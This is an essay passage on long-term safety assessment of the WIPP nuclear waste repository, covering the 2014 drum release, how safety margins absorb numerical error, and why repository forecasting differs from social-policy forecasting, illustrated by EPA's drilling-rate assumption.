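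Andréassian proposes judging a model's explanations separately from its predictions. Over 10,000 years, only the explanations can be tested much. Regulators can still act because they don't need an accurate dose estimate. If the model predicts a hundredth of the permitted dose, the true dose can be ten times higher than predicted and the repository will still comply. This margin protects against errors in the numbers, but not against a route to the surface that the model omits.

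### The 2014 release

On 14 February 2014, a drum burst underground at WIPP. Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed it with nitrate salts and an organic cat litter, which reacted and overheated. Small amounts of plutonium and americium escaped through the ventilation system, and 22 workers received low doses. WIPP took almost three years to resume putting waste underground.

The 10,000-year assessment covers the period after people have sealed the mine and the salt has closed around the waste. In 2014 the mine was still open and fans were pushing air through it, so the accident that year didn't refute the assessment. For the same reason, the 15 years of operation before it were no evidence that the assessment was right.

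But the accident weakened the assumption that the drums contain what the records state. The daily safety rules and the long-run assessment both rely on it, so these two safety arguments are less independent than they appear. The damage to the long-run assessment is probably small, since that assessment depends more on the total amount of plutonium than on how one drum was packed.

### Where the comparison with social policy fails

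Publishing a forecast doesn't change how salt flows, so repository models avoid the problem of performative prediction. Their physics is also better known, and economists have nothing as dependable as Darcy's law for how employers set wages when a whole generation stays in school longer.

Engineers can also make their task easier in ways that a cabinet can't. They can assume faster corrosion than they expect, or make the canister thicker, and the repository will still pass if the margin is large enough. A cabinet deciding whether to fund preschool can't build in a backup in case the labour market stops rewarding education. If it makes every assumption pessimistic, it will reject good programmes along with bad ones, and children will miss out on the good ones.

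Repository assessments do contain one forecast about human behaviour. The most likely way for waste to escape from WIPP is for someone to drill into it while looking for oil or gas, after everyone has forgotten it is there. EPA requires assessors to assume that drilling in the surrounding region continues at the average rate of the past century, rather than predict what the energy industry will be like thousands of years from now.

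The 1996 assessment put that rate at about 47 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. By 2019 an oil boom had raised the figure to about 99. The assumed drilling rate had more than doubled in 23 years, while the salt had hardly changed. WIPP still met the limits at the higher rate, so regulators could accept a crude rule about drilling. But a similar rule about wages in the 2050s would largely determine whether preschool appears to repay its cost.
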